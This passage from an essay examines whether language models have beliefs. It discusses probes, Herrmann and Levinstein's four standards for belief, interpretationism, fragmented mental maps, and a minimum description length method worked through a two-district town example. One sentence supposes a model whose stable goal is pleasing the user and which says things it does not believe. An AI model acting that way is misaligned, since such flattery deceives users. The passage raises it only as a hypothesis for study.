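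Millière and Buckner also describe a way to check whether a mistake comes from a wrong representation. Researchers read the representation when the system errs, correct it, and see whether the output becomes correct too. Suppose the network with two conflicting maps sends a driver south from Newtown when the destination is in Oldtown. A probe trained on Oldtown trips might read the destination's direction as "south". If changing this to "west" makes the network send the driver to the bridge, the mistake probably came from a wrong map and wasn't random.

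### Patterns that help to predict

Freeborn's test for real patterns comes from Daniel Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns". Applied to people, it implies that someone has a belief if attributing it to them describes their behavior more efficiently than a list of their actions would. Goldstein and Levinstein call the general approach *interpretationism*. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behavior and that behavior is complex enough, and what goes on inside the system is not directly relevant.

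We treat other people this way. A friend who knew Lewis's two layouts of Princeton, and where he used each, could have predicted which way he would point without looking inside his head. The approach can therefore justify attributing two maps to one person, and it gives a reason to stop at two if a third would not improve the predictions.

The main objection is that very different machinery can produce the same behavior. Millière and Buckner mention the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up replies in a database of all possible exchanges. The table of routes raises the same problem. It always gives the right directions on ordinary trips, and a map of the town describes those directions much more briefly than a list of 992 routes. An observer who saw only ordinary trips would therefore conclude that the table contains a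 map. The standard works only if the observer has also seen behavior that distinguishes a table from a map, such as how the system handles detours.

### Four standards for a belief

A researcher who can look inside a system doesn't have to rely on behavior alone. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for an internal representation to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The representation here is a state that a language model uses to mark a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely. It can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

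*Accuracy* requires what a researcher reads from the model to be mostly true, at least on questions we would expect the model to know the answer to. A fragmented system can be accurate. For example, the network with two conflicting maps is nearly always right if few rides cross back to Oldtown. Accuracy is also weak evidence, because on most lists of settled facts, truth correlates with other properties, such as being easy to check online. One set of probes scored over 80% on common facts, but only 40% to 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with "not", such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

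*Coherence* means that beliefs should be consistent with each other and not change when someone rewords a sentence. The method used to read individual beliefs should also work for combinations of them, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A fragmented system can be coherent within each fragment but not across them.

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that coherence alone can't identify a belief, because many properties other than truth are coherent. One is being true in some particular possible world, which fits a fragment well. The fragment of Lewis's beliefs in which the railroad ran north–south consistently described a Princeton that did not exist. If all the questions in a coherence test fall within one fragment, a wrong map can pass as easily as an accurate one.

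*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation as a person relies on a belief. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain rather than a newspaper. If a researcher edits its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. A fragmented system can also pass this test, since each of the town network's maps guides the directions it gives in one district.

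*Uniformity* requires the model to represent truth in the same way on every subject, so that a method for reading its beliefs about cities also works for its beliefs about numbers. This is the hardest requirement for a fragmented system because it must hold across fragments, while the other three can be met within each one. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence that language models do not fully meet it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activations that separated true from false sentences seemed to differ between plain statements about cities and negated ones. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model that tracks truth piecemeal has beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation.

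They require uniformity because a researcher who has found a uniform representation can use it to read what a model believes about subjects where nobody knows the right answer. How uniform a representation looks depends partly on the available tools, and a better method might show one scheme where today's probes show several.

Uniformity is also about the format of a representation, not its content. Two conflicting maps could share a format, and one probe would then decode both. A single map could also appear in two formats, as the Othello board did in the network that learned a copy of the game with scrambled square names. A lack of uniformity is therefore a reason to look for fragments, but it does not show that there are any.

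The four requirements separate our two cases. Lewis's beliefs were often accurate and partly coherent, and he acted on them, though nobody could have checked his brain for uniformity. The table of routes gives accurate directions, but it has no internal record of the driver's corner that could be accurate or guide a turn.

### When the answers change with the prompt

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have representations, and that these help produce the models' outputs. One of their examples is the successful editing of Othello-GPT's board representation.

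They also cite work that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, turned prompts into outputs. When writing poetry, the model activated possible rhyming words before writing the line that led up to them. It answered some questions by combining separately stored facts. It also used the same core features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, with separate machinery only for the final translation. These shared features make it less likely that the model has a separate picture of the world for each language, although they don't guarantee consistent answers.

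Goldstein and Levinstein count several findings as evidence against their view, including the false streets of Manhattan and the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to conclude that "B is A". They suggest that the representations may be present here but very complex and sensitive to context. This may be true, but, as with Lewis's fragments, we can test it only after stating which contexts bring out which representation.

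Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether the models also have beliefs and desires. They think the instability of the models' answers may be the most serious threat to the view that they do, and suggest two replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another only wants to write a poem. Alternatively, the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it does not believe.

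The idea that each conversation has a new agent has the same weakness as the idea of unlimited fragments, because some set of agents will fit any set of answers. The idea of a stable goal is easier to test. If the model has one underlying belief but gives different answers, a researcher should be able to find something inside it that stays the same while the answers change.

### Counting the cost of fragments

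One way to stop fragments from multiplying is to charge for them. A tester writes down the shortest description they can find of the system's answers and adds up the length of its parts:

$$L = L(\text{fragments}) + L(\text{rule for when each applies}) + L(\text{remaining errors}).$$

They then compare the total with the length of a plain list of the answers, and with the length of a single model plus a list of exceptions. Statisticians call the general idea *minimum description length*.

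This example uses the two-district town, with invented lengths and error counts. The tester uses detours to bring the driver to every corner and records the network's next turn for each destination, which gives 992 answers. We measure length in bits. One bit settles a choice between two options, so specifying one of four turns takes 2 bits and specifying one of 32 corners takes 5. The plain list of answers therefore takes $992 \times 2 = 1{,}984$ bits.

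Describing a street takes 12 bits, which cover the corner at each end and the direction between them. The whole town has 49 streets, so its map takes 588 bits. We add 100 bits for the method of finding a route on a map. An exception also takes 12 bits, 10 to identify one of the 992 answers and 2 to give the turn. If there are two maps, we add one bit for each of the 32 corners to specify which map applies there.

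The network with the accurate map makes ten stray errors. The network with two conflicting maps also makes ten stray errors. In addition, it answers "south" whenever the driver is in Newtown and the destination is in Oldtown, which is wrong in 240 of 256 cases. After a detour, the network with stored routes keeps following its old list of turns, which agrees with the true map 300 times by chance.

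| Network | Plain list | One map plus exceptions | Two maps, a rule for switching, and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate map | 1,984 | 808 | 852 |
| Two conflicting maps | 1,984 | 3,688 | 842 |
| Stored routes | 1,984 | 8,992 | 9,036 |

The shortest description is different for each network. For the network with conflicting maps, it uses 576 bits for the two district maps, 12 for the bridge on the Oldtown map, 2 for the direction "south" on the Newtown map, 100 for the route-finding method, 32 for the switching rule and 120 for the stray errors, a total of 842 bits. Describing the same network with a single accurate map would need 250 exceptions. For the network with the accurate map, a second map only makes the description longer, because the switching rule doesn't prevent any errors.

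Further fragments are also justified only if they reduce the total number of bits. If we cut each district map in half, the switching rule needs 2 bits per corner instead of 1, so the total rises by at least 32 bits with no fewer errors. If we used 992 fragments with one answer each, they would need as many bits as the plain list, plus the bits for a rule for when each one applies.

The method also shows how much evidence an attribution needs. Lewis's four answers about the street and the railroad would take only 4 bits to list, and any description of two maps would be longer. One would have to watch him find his way around Princeton many times to justify attributing two maps to him by this method.

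The result depends on the language of the description. An efficient way of listing many exceptions would reduce the 3,688 bits to about 1,900, slightly less than the plain list, but two maps would still be far shorter. Now suppose the language also allows general exceptions, such as "in Newtown, answer 'south' for every destination in Oldtown". This exception takes the same 32 bits to mark the districts and 2 bits for the turn, so one map with the exception takes 842 bits, exactly as many as two maps. The tester could break the tie by asking for the distance and bearing from each Newtown corner to each Oldtown corner. A second map would account for all of these answers, while the instruction to go south would account for few of them.

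A small difference between totals, such as the 44 bits between 808 and 852, is inconclusive because another reasonable language could reverse it. The choice of language usually matters less when there are many thousands of answers.

The method is much harder to apply when nobody knows the domain. In the town, we know all the corners and can guess what the maps might be. For a language model, a tester can compare only the descriptions that someone has thought of, and no general procedure finds the shortest one. Finding a short description is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find one, which matters for the conjecture that Othello-GPT has no compact algorithm. To guard against inventing fragments to fit the data, a tester can choose the maps and the switching rule using half of the questions and count errors on the other half.

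Finally, the totals describe a network's answers, not how it produces them, so they can't distinguish a network with a map from one that separately stores the correct turn for each of the 992 pairs of corner and destination. To tell them apart, one could close a street and train both networks on new routes for a few of the trips that used it. The network with a map might then reroute the other affected trips as well, whereas the one with separate entries would have to learn each new turn individually.
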